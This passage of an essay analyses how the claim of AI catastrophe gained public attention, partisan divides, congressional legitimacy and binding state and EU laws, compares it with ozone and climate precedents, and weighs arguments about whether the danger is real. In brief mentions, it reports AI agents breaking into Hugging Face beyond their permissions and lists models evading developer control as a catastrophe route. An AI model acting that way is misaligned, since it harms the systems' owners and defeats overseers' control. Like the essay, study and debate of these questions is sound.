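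The Argument asked the same voters both kinds of question, which makes its poll especially useful. Only 6 per cent listed AI among their top two issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction likely but did not list AI, and only about 2 per cent both thought it likely and listed AI. Most who ranked AI highly must therefore have had another reason, such as jobs. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, suggests that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. This matches Ungar's account of a hot crisis.

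More people name AI as important when they can name many issues. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 1,119 adults, taken on 8–12 October, in which 35 per cent counted AI among the most important issues for their vote, compared with 85 per cent for the economy, 69 per cent for health care and 64 per cent for the war with Iran. The 35 per cent also includes people who care about data centres or jobs but do not fear extinction.

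These were the claim's main rivals for attention in the autumn of 2026. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) likewise puts the economy, health care and Iran at the top of voters' priorities. On election day, PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) found that about four in ten voters considered the economy the most important issue and about three in ten chose the state of democracy. In Britain, the Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2026) finds that the cost of living, the health service and the economy have been the most commonly reported issues since October 2022.

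A low ranking can weaken a claim in Congress. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), an April survey of senior congressional staff, found that only 6 per cent expected AI or data centres to be among voters' three most important issues, while 93 per cent expected the cost of living to be. Legislators who trust their staff's judgement have little reason to risk much over AI, though the staff might answer differently after September.

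But a claim can succeed and still rank low. In Gallup's September poll, the environment, pollution and climate change together also got 1 per cent, although the United States has had national laws against pollution for more than half a century. An agency with a legal duty and a budget can work on a problem that few people name to a pollster, but AI catastrophe has no such agency.

By the definition used here, the claim has won attention. Congress has held hearings on it, and large majorities express concern when pollsters ask specifically about this danger.

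### How far liberals and conservatives have drawn apart

In 2023, American liberals and conservatives were about equally worried about AI ending humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who are concerned has since risen from 42 to 61 per cent, while the share of conservatives has barely changed, from 45 to 44 per cent.

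The partisan gap varies with the question. Politico found at least moderate fear among 70 per cent of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60 per cent of Donald Trump's. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a wider gap in late September, when 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. That question covers every kind of risk, so the difference may partly reflect worries about jobs or who runs the companies.

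Opinion on global warming divided in much the same way. The sociologists Riley Dunlap and Aaron McCright report in *A Widening Gap* (2008) that in the late 1990s about half of Democrats and half of Republicans said the effects of warming had already begun. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats said so, but only about two-fifths of Republicans. The gap opened mostly because Democrats became more worried, as liberals have about AI.

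Who delivers the warning may be part of the cause. In August, Engagious (2026), a firm that tests political messages, told people that they should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. When a president calls the danger a hoax, his supporters have another reason to doubt it.

AI policy is not yet identified with one party in the way environmental policy largely is. Pew Research Center (2026) found in July that Democrats had a 14-point lead over Republicans on environmental policy, but 51 per cent of adults agreed with neither party on AI. Slowing AI also has substantial support among both parties' voters. The Express Tribune reports that 58 per cent of Harris voters and 44 per cent of Trump voters in the Politico poll wanted a pause in development.

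Republicans may want regulation without accepting the claim about catastrophe. Engagious tested six policies, and people supported them whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. The 86 per cent support for independent safety standards in Quinnipiac's poll is therefore poor evidence that the catastrophe claim has succeeded, since many of those respondents may simply want companies to test what they sell.

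### Legitimacy in Congress, agencies and courts

Congress accepted that the government should study dangers to humanity as a whole when it passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022, as part of the annual defence bill. The act ordered a federal assessment, which the research organisation RAND prepared and published in 2024 as *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*. It covers AI alongside nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, supervolcanoes and asteroids.

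Since then, members of both parties have sponsored the FRONTIER Act, and the House Science Committee has voted unanimously to write the federal testing centre into law. A member could support either measure because of cyberattacks alone, so they are weaker evidence of the claim's acceptance than a law about catastrophe itself would be. President Trump, meanwhile, has dismissed the danger. The claim has therefore gained legitimacy in Washington, but this is contested, with more acceptance in Congress than in the White House.

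The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, opened an inquiry in the summer of 2026. CBS News reported in October, in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, that the agency had demanded documents from both companies to learn about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

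The FTC's inquiry is serious, and Anthropic has said that it could bring significant costs and changes to how the company designs models. But the FTC is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive business practices. If a company tells customers that a product is safer than it is, the agency can act without taking a position on whether AI could cause human extinction. The inquiry makes AI safety incidents a proper subject for a regulator, but it adds much less legitimacy to the claim that they could lead to catastrophe.

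The claim is harder to bring to court. To sue in an American federal court, a person generally has to show an injury that has happened or is imminent, and nobody can yet show either for an AI catastrophe. Climate campaigners overcame a similar obstacle in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), in which the Supreme Court let Massachusetts sue because rising seas were already taking its coastal land. If an AI agent damaged a company's systems, the company could sue over the damage, but the judge would not need to decide whether AI might one day kill everyone.

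### Which binding rules exist

Congress has passed no law that requires AI developers to guard against catastrophe. The president's accord with six companies relies on them to police themselves. The most relevant binding rules come from the European Union and two American states.

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Danger it covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force. The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025 and the European Commission's power to enforce them in August 2026 | "Systemic risk" from the most capable general-purpose models | Test models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect models from theft |
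| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | In force since January 2026 | "Catastrophic risk", meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Publish a safety framework, report on new models and critical incidents, and protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 | Severe harm from frontier models, on terms close to California's | Publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours |

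The European law's definition of systemic risk covers serious effects on public health, safety and society as a whole. Its preamble mentions weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and models that copy themselves, but the law does not use the word "extinction". The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to withdraw a model from the European market. That power is the closest any of these laws comes to a means of slowing or stopping AI development. But the law's duties apply to models that companies sell or offer in Europe, so a developer could use a dangerous model inside its American offices without breaching them.

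California's law fills part of that gap. Large developers must send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The law also lists the main routes to an AI catastrophe, including help with biological weapons and a model that evades its developer's control. Its threshold of 50 casualties is far below human extinction, but a rule to prevent extinction would have to cover the same early steps.

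The Californian penalties are small. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2 per cent of revenue for the smallest company the law treats as a large developer. The law also counts a model as frontier only if its training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, so a developer that found a way to build an equally dangerous model with less computation could escape the rules. The European threshold is ten times lower, and the Commission can add models that fall below it.

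Both laws meet the definition of action in their own arenas because they are binding and aimed at this danger. California's law mainly requires disclosure, much as the Vienna Convention did on ozone. It does not count as federal action, but it shows that the claim can lead to a law without the federal government.

No treaty limits AI in order to prevent a catastrophe. The Council of Europe opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024, but it deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

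### The marks beside the precedents

The table below compares AI with ozone depletion just before the Montreal Protocol, climate change on two dates, and nuclear winter. Climate change had to be marked again for both dates. By the autumn of 1988, James Hansen had become famous and reporters were writing freely about the greenhouse effect. But hardly anyone in Washington could point to a profit from acting on it, and governments had not yet convened the IPCC.

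Climate change today scores 2 for scientific authority, because independent groups agree on the human cause of warming and science academies endorse the finding. It also scores 2 for incentives, because companies have invested heavily in solar power, wind turbines and batteries. It scores only 1 for sponsorship in this arena, because Trump ordered the United States to leave the IPCC and the UN climate convention in January 2026.

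| | AI catastrophe, December 2026 | Ozone, early September 1987 | Climate, autumn 1988 | Climate, December 2026 | Nuclear winter, end of 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific authority | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Popularisers | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Media attention | At least 1 | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Dramatisation | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Economic incentives | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Institutional sponsor | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
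| Highest federal level | Legitimacy so far, contested | Action soon afterwards | Legitimacy soon afterwards | Action in 2022, since partly undone | Legitimacy soon afterwards |

The action on climate was a 2022 law that offered hundreds of billions of dollars in tax credits for clean energy and related technology. In 2025, Congress ended many of the credits ahead of schedule, which shows that action can be reversed. This is the first case in these trials in which a claim that scored 2 for incentives lost ground after it had won.

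A simple sum of the differences between the marks, leaving out media attention, puts AI one point away from climate change in 1988 and from nuclear winter, and two points away from ozone in 1987 and from climate change today. The sum treats a step from 0 to 1 as equal to a step from 1 to 2, which is questionable. Climate change in 1988 and nuclear winter each had a 0 for incentives. AI has no 0, so Hannigan's list does not predict that the claim about AI risk will fail.

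Climate change in 1988 and nuclear winter have identical marks, so we need other evidence to distinguish them. The science of AI risk resembles that of nuclear winter, because in both cases researchers have had to argue from models and partial evidence about a disaster that has never happened. In most other ways, AI is closer to climate change in 1988. With both, outside events suddenly gave familiar warnings a large audience, governments set up scientific panels, and the remedy threatened some of the richest companies in the country. Interest in nuclear winter also faded within a few years, while researchers, campaigners and public institutes are still expanding their work on AI risk.

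Climate change in 1988 is therefore the best match. Within four years, that claim had led to a UN convention that the United States ratified, but the convention set no binding limit on emissions. If AI followed a similar path, there would be more official reports and perhaps a general agreement, but binding federal limits would take decades. The timing cannot be predicted from this comparison, because another break-in could change the politics of AI far faster than one hot summer changed the politics of climate.

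### Changing the two most doubtful marks

The marks for economic incentives and the institutional sponsor are the most doubtful. A tester could raise the incentives mark to 2 because Anthropic has spent money in support of regulation, or lower it to 0 because nobody has clearly invested to profit from strict rules. The sponsor mark could rise to 2 if the tester gave full credit to the UN panel and the British institute. The table shows how many points would separate AI from each precedent after such changes.

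| Marks for AI | Ozone, 1987 | Climate, 1988 | Climate, 2026 | Nuclear winter, 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As marked | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Incentives raised to 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Sponsor raised to 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Both raised to 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Incentives lowered to 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The result is sensitive to small changes in the marks. If both marks rise by one point, AI exactly matches ozone on the eve of the Montreal Protocol. If incentives fall by one point, AI exactly matches nuclear winter. Two reasonable testers with the same evidence could therefore reach opposite conclusions about which precedent to expect AI to follow. A stricter tester might lower dramatisation to 1, but this would not change which precedent is closest, because all four have a 2 and AI would move one point further from each.

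Even a perfect match with ozone would be less reassuring to campaigners than the marks suggest, because the comparison leaves out costs, which are far higher for AI developers than they were for DuPont.

If only the mark for its sponsor rose, AI risk would have the same marks as climate change had in early December 1997, just before governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol, which the United States never ratified. A stronger federal testing centre could raise that mark fairly soon if Congress gave it a secure mandate and enough money. Judging by Kyoto, a stronger sponsor would not be enough unless someone also expected to profit from the rules.

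## What a match can say about whether the danger is real

A sceptic could accept how AI risk was assessed on every condition and still use the results against the claim that AI could cause a catastrophe. A bestselling philosopher and a Nobel laureate spread the claim, and a century of plays and films illustrated it. A few people with technology fortunes paid for research on it, and AI companies gave warnings that also advertised the power of their products. Institutes then formed around the subject, with staff whose careers depend on it. Even the scientists who vouch for the danger may have picked up their opinions from the same books and meetings. With this much help, the claim would probably have become famous whether or not it was true.

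People have put this argument in several ways. In the podcast interviews that Koçak and colleagues analysed, two speakers said that fiction and culture had taught people to fear AI. One speaker blamed men's anxiety about their status, and one compared talk of doom to a new religion whose believers make up a mechanism when asked for one. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes warnings of extinction as "sociotechnical fictions" that draw on the authority of science, and as "wishful worries", imagined threats that overshadow urgent present ones.

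Sceptics are right that fame is no evidence of danger if the same campaign would have made an unreal danger just as famous. Anyone who became worried only because other people were worried should then reconsider. But many sceptics also conclude that the danger probably isn't real, which follows only if unreal dangers attract such campaigns more often than real ones do.

### A trial of the argument in 1998

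The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, used the same argument against two environmental claims in October 1998. Its analyst Ben Lieberman attributed the alarm over ozone to the interests of those who raised it. In his account, NASA, the EPA and other agencies had come to rely on the subject for funding, environmental groups had gained an official role in the talks, reporters preferred the frightening version, and CFC producers expected to earn more from substitutes. In March 1988, NASA's ozone panel presented a summary to the press without the full report, so outside scientists could not check it.

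Lieberman then argued that the climate claim was developing in the same way and involved some of the same people. Robert Watson, who had chaired the ozone panel, now chaired the IPCC. Lieberman concluded that the Montreal Protocol was a costly overreaction to "a largely non-existent problem", and that Kyoto would be the same mistake at a much higher cost.

He was right about some of the exaggeration. In a 1992 book, Al Gore repeated reports of blind rabbits and salmon in Patagonia. No evidence linked the blindness to ozone loss, and Greenpeace, one of the original sources, later conceded that the story was untrue, according to Lieberman. In February 1992 NASA held an "emergency" press conference to warn that an ozone hole was likely to open over the Arctic. Within days the Senate voted 96 to 0 to speed up the end of CFCs, but the hole did not appear that spring.

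Lieberman's best factual point was that most measurements showed no long-term rise in ultraviolet light at ground level. He added that even a 10 per cent loss of ozone would affect people about as much as moving 60 miles closer to the equator. But governments had signed the treaty mainly to prevent much larger losses later, like those in the simulation of a world without it. By 1998 rich countries had almost stopped making CFCs, so one would expect the lack of visible harm whether the danger had never been real or governments had acted in time.

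Later evidence favours the second explanation. Since about 2000, ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica have fallen roughly a third of the way back to their level before the ozone hole, according to WMO. Paul Newman, a longtime leader of NASA's ozone research, says on a UNEP page that the holes now form later, break up earlier and tend to be smaller than in previous decades. Weather still causes large swings, as it did in 2026, but WMO (2025) credits international action for the long-term improvement.

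The health benefits are harder to establish. Slides from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) cite a UNEP estimate that action on CFCs avoids 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cases of cataract. These figures come from models, since nobody can count prevented illnesses, and a sceptic can still dispute their size. The outcome on climate is clearer. The planet kept warming after 1998, and in 2021 the IPCC stated that human activity was unequivocally responsible.

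Lieberman's account of how two claims gained recognition was partly accurate, yet both dangers were real. Someone can therefore explain a claim's success without mentioning the danger and still be wrong to dismiss the claim, though two famous cases cannot show that arguments of this kind usually fail.

### What a match does to the probability

Suppose a claim counts as a match when its features resemble those of claims that gained recognition. How much a match should change anyone's mind about whether the danger is real depends on how often real dangers and false alarms each produce a match.

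Someone who starts with a 10 per cent probability that a claimed danger is real would expect 100 out of 1,000 such claims to be true and 900 to be false. All the numbers here are illustrative.

| Share of real dangers that match | Share of unreal dangers that match | Matches among 100 real and 900 unreal dangers | Probability that a matching danger is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 50 and 360 | 50 in 410, about 12% |
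| 50% | 50% | 50 and 450 | 50 in 500, 10% |
| 30% | 60% | 30 and 540 | 30 in 570, about 5% |

If real dangers match slightly more often than unreal ones, a match slightly raises the probability that the danger is real. If both match equally often, the probability doesn't change, and if unreal dangers match twice as often, a low probability falls by roughly half. For a match to raise the probability from 10 to 50 per cent, real dangers would have to match nine times as often as unreal ones, which seems very unlikely for a test that is mostly about publicity and money.

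Someone who fears AI could defend the first row by arguing that real dangers produce findings and sometimes victims, which help campaigners recruit scientists and sponsors, while unreal dangers tend to lose supporters as researchers find nothing. A sceptic could defend the last row by arguing that real dangers, such as raw sewage, are often slow and dull, while a campaigner who is free to ignore the facts can pick the most frightening story available. Both accounts are plausible, so two people could agree on all six of AI's marks and still move their estimates in opposite directions.

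How long a claim has lasted may also matter. If scientists have had twenty years to refute a claim and have not managed to, that is some evidence in its favour. The evidence is weaker for the AI catastrophe claim, because for most of its history nobody had a system capable enough to test the claim on.

### Why past alarms cannot settle the two rates

The obvious way to find out how often such warnings are right is to count past cases. The sociologist Allan Mazur took 31 public controversies over the health risks of technology between 1948 and 1971 from an earlier researcher's list and checked the warnings against later knowledge. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's book, reports that 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not.

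That is 58 per cent, but every case on the list had already become a public controversy. The list leaves out real dangers that nobody noticed and false alarms that nobody believed, so it cannot show how often either kind becomes a controversy.

Armstrong, Green and Soon (2011) reached the opposite result in another count. In *Research to date on Forecasting for the Manmade Global Warming Alarm*, they told a congressional subcommittee that none of the forecasts in 26 past alarms had proved correct. Green (2011), in *The Global Warming Alarm*, explains that 26 of the 71 proposed cases qualified because they forecast human catastrophe from environmental damage, were endorsed by experts, politicians and the media, and came with calls for strong action. Those criteria come close to a match, so the result looks like strong support for the sceptics.

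Armstrong and Green's finding that none of the alarms was correct depends entirely on how they coded the cases. Their list includes asbestos and lung disease, lead in petrol, second-hand smoke, CFCs, and radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into homes. Gelman (2013), a statistician who had worked on radon for years, found in *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* that they had coded the radon forecast −1, meaning an effect in the wrong direction. Taken literally, this means that radon in the home saves lives, whereas Gelman understood it to cause several thousand extra cancers a year in the United States. Counting just these five alarms as correct raises the share of correct alarms from zero to 19 per cent.

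In a third count, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, published by the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases that critics had called needless regulation. About a third turned out to be real risks, and the evidence on another third was still unsettled. Only four met their definition of a false positive, including the 1976 American programme to vaccinate everyone against a swine flu epidemic that never came.

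That definition was strict. It required that regulators had acted and that scientists were later highly confident that the risk did not exist. A group called the Scientific Alliance objected, in a critique on the business website Cambridge Network, that this excludes scares that never led to regulation. Its example was the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism, which led some parents to leave their children unprotected. The objection is fair here, because an alarm can be famous and false without leading to regulation. The 88 cases also came only from critics' lists, so four in 88 is not a reliable estimate of the share of all alarms that are false.

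There are too few cases for better coding to solve the problem. By the usual statistical standards, a researcher would need nearly 400 real dangers and 400 unreal ones to reliably distinguish a rate of 50 per cent from one of 40 per cent. Distinguishing 30 per cent from 60 per cent would still take about 40 of each. The researcher would also have to code every case on all six conditions.

No list of past alarms can include a correct warning of human extinction, because nobody would have survived to write the list. Survivors would therefore find that every past alarm about extinction had been false, whether the risk had been large or small. On a related point, Gelman thinks comparisons with limited risks such as radon and power lines tend to trivialise climate change.

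### Why scientific authority is different

Mazur found that the amount of news coverage had no apparent relation to whether a warning was true. Warnings that journalists or their sources had hyped were no more or less likely to be true than the rest. But warnings from ordinary research at recognised scientific institutions were more often true than those from government agencies or citizens' groups.

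Of the six conditions, the scientific one depends most directly on whether the danger is real. A scientist who measures something may get an unwelcome answer, whereas a good writer can make an unreal danger as vivid as a real one, and a donor or a company can back either. If ozone over Antarctica had stayed level in the 1980s, the British Antarctic Survey's instruments would have shown that, however many people had read about CFCs. The other five conditions can also reflect the facts, but mostly through the science. NASA's maps, for example, made a powerful image because the satellite had measured a real loss.

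Suppose, again for illustration, that researchers propose a test that would be positive for 80 per cent of real dangers and only 10 per cent of unreal ones. Starting again from 10 per cent, a positive result would raise the probability to 47 per cent, far more than a match does in any row of the table. But if the test is poor, or if outsiders cannot check it, it might be positive for 40 per cent of unreal dangers, and a positive result would then raise the probability only to 18 per cent. Combining such a result with a match would count the same evidence twice unless the match leaves out scientific authority.

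A mark for scientific authority is only a rough sign of good evidence, because it records what scientists have published and endorsed. The scare over the MMR vaccine and autism began with a 1998 study of twelve children in the *Lancet*, a leading medical journal. Large studies then found no link, and in 2004 ten of the study's authors withdrew their support for its findings. A warning can also be right without this authority. DDT did harm a wide range of wildlife, although Rachel Carson's warning about it broke two of the rules. She was not working at a research institution at the time. Mazur found that warnings were more often valid when they appeared in isolation, but Carson's book followed a false alarm over cranberries and a true one over the drug thalidomide.

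The AI catastrophe claim does poorly on both of Mazur's signs. It began with a philosopher and a self-taught theorist, and the warnings of September 2026 came amid much other alarming news about AI. But Mazur's rules came from a few dozen health scares, and they are more useful for deciding which warnings to believe early on than for judging one that researchers have begun to test. The observations from 2026 should now count for more than the credentials of the people who first raised the alarm.

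### Is it a moral panic?

In November 2026 the AI researcher Sasha Luccioni and the philosopher Travis LaCroix made a more theoretical version of the argument from origins. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* draws on the sociologist Stanley Cohen's idea of a moral panic. In Cohen's account, the press exaggerates a minor incident, public figures condemn a group as a threat to society, experts propose remedies, and the resulting controls often outlast the panic.

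Luccioni and LaCroix think the alarm over AI follows this pattern with two changes, which they call an inversion. The people who spread the alarm are the heads, chief scientists and investors of the companies that make the technology, and its target is an imaginary, all-powerful version of their software instead of a group of outsiders. Like Calo, Luccioni and LaCroix think the warnings advertise the product.

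"AI" covers so many kinds of software that a finding about one may not apply to another, and people often switch from discussing existing systems to discussing imagined ones without noticing. Strict licensing could protect the largest companies from smaller competitors. Both points would hold even if advanced AI were extremely dangerous.

Luccioni and LaCroix define a moral panic as outrage that far exceeds the objective harm. To show that fear of catastrophe is a moral panic, they would need some estimate of the danger, and they give none. The only finding of exaggerated fear that they cite in support is about AI companions and social isolation. They therefore assume that the danger is small in order to call the fear a panic, and a reader could easily take that label as a reason to think the danger is small.

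The claim that AI companies started the alarm is also weak, because the warnings are older than the companies. Even if executives do exaggerate the danger to impress investors, that only makes their warnings poor evidence. If they would say the same thing whether or not the danger was real, listeners should ignore their warnings rather than conclude that there is no danger.

Luccioni and LaCroix treat the break-in at Hugging Face as a failure of OpenAI's security that talk of "rogue" agents helped to excuse. They are right that the company should answer for it, but careless security and an agent that ignores its limits can both contribute to an incident, and blaming the company does not change what the agents did. In a footnote they say only that the agents went online to examine datasets, which is much milder than other accounts, which describe an unauthorised attack.

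Later in the same paper, Luccioni and LaCroix praise the Montreal Protocol as a treaty that governments adopted while the science was still developing and then adjusted. Ozone depletion also had frightening headlines, profitable substitutes and a major producer calling for controls. Lieberman used those facts to dismiss ozone depletion. Luccioni and LaCroix evidently don't dismiss it, so they too need something besides the social history to distinguish ozone depletion from AI risk.

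### Should sociologists judge the danger?

Hannigan's agnostic stance rules out the sceptical argument as well as the alarmed one, because a sociologist who declines to judge whether a danger is real cannot call it unreal either. Betts, in the 1997 review of Hannigan, thought declining to judge was a mistake. Betts argued that sociologists who study an idea as an ideology are right not to assume that its truth is enough to explain its success, but that this rule does not oblige them to ignore the causes and size of environmental damage in the rest of their work.

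Betts added that agnosticism doesn't guarantee objectivity or freedom from values. Deciding not to study a danger also has political consequences, and it leaves the subject to natural scientists and, in a crisis, to economists. Hannigan had dismissed a more engaged sociology as activism, and Betts replied that taking environmental stress seriously is activism only in the weak sense that every choice of research is.

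Constructionists have a good defence of the method. If sociologists explain the success of true claims by their truth, they will look for social causes only behind false ones, and they won't be able to explain why a true claim about sewage failed to gain recognition. The sociologist David Bloor called the alternative "symmetry": the same kinds of cause should explain true and false beliefs. Hannigan's point that few sociologists can check the science applies at least as strongly to frontier AI models.

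The two positions are compatible if applied to different questions. Symmetry is a sensible rule for working out why the AI catastrophe claim spread. Betts is right that somebody still has to find out how dangerous AI is, and sociologists can help with parts of that, such as whether a company's staff feel free to report a failure.

### When a claim's origins should count against it

If a person believes a claim because of who is making it, learning where the claim came from should lower their confidence. Suppose someone raises their estimate of AI risk from 10 to 30 per cent because a hundred experts signed a letter, then learns that nearly all of them took their view from the same book. The hundred signatures now count for little more than one opinion, and the estimate should fall back towards 10 per cent. The discovery removes a reason to believe in the risk but is not evidence against it,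 so the estimate should not fall to zero.

The origin of evidence also matters when someone with a stake produced it and others cannot check it. Lawyers preparing a case against the makers of the MMR vaccine had paid Andrew Wakefield, the lead author of the 1998 *Lancet* study, but the journal's readers did not know this at the time. When they found out, they had good reason to distrust the data, even before considering the larger studies. Similar caution applies to an AI developer's account of its own unreleased models.

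People can reasonably become less confident that a danger is real than they were at the start if a real danger should have left traces and proper searches have found none. That happened with the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism. Comparable evidence for AI would require years of independent tests in which capable agents stayed within their permissions and could not tell they were being tested.

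Where evidence comes from matters much less when people can check it for themselves. Molina and Rowland wanted publicity and worked with a campaign group, but other chemists could repeat the measurements. Server logs from companies that AI agents have broken into are also evidence that others can check.
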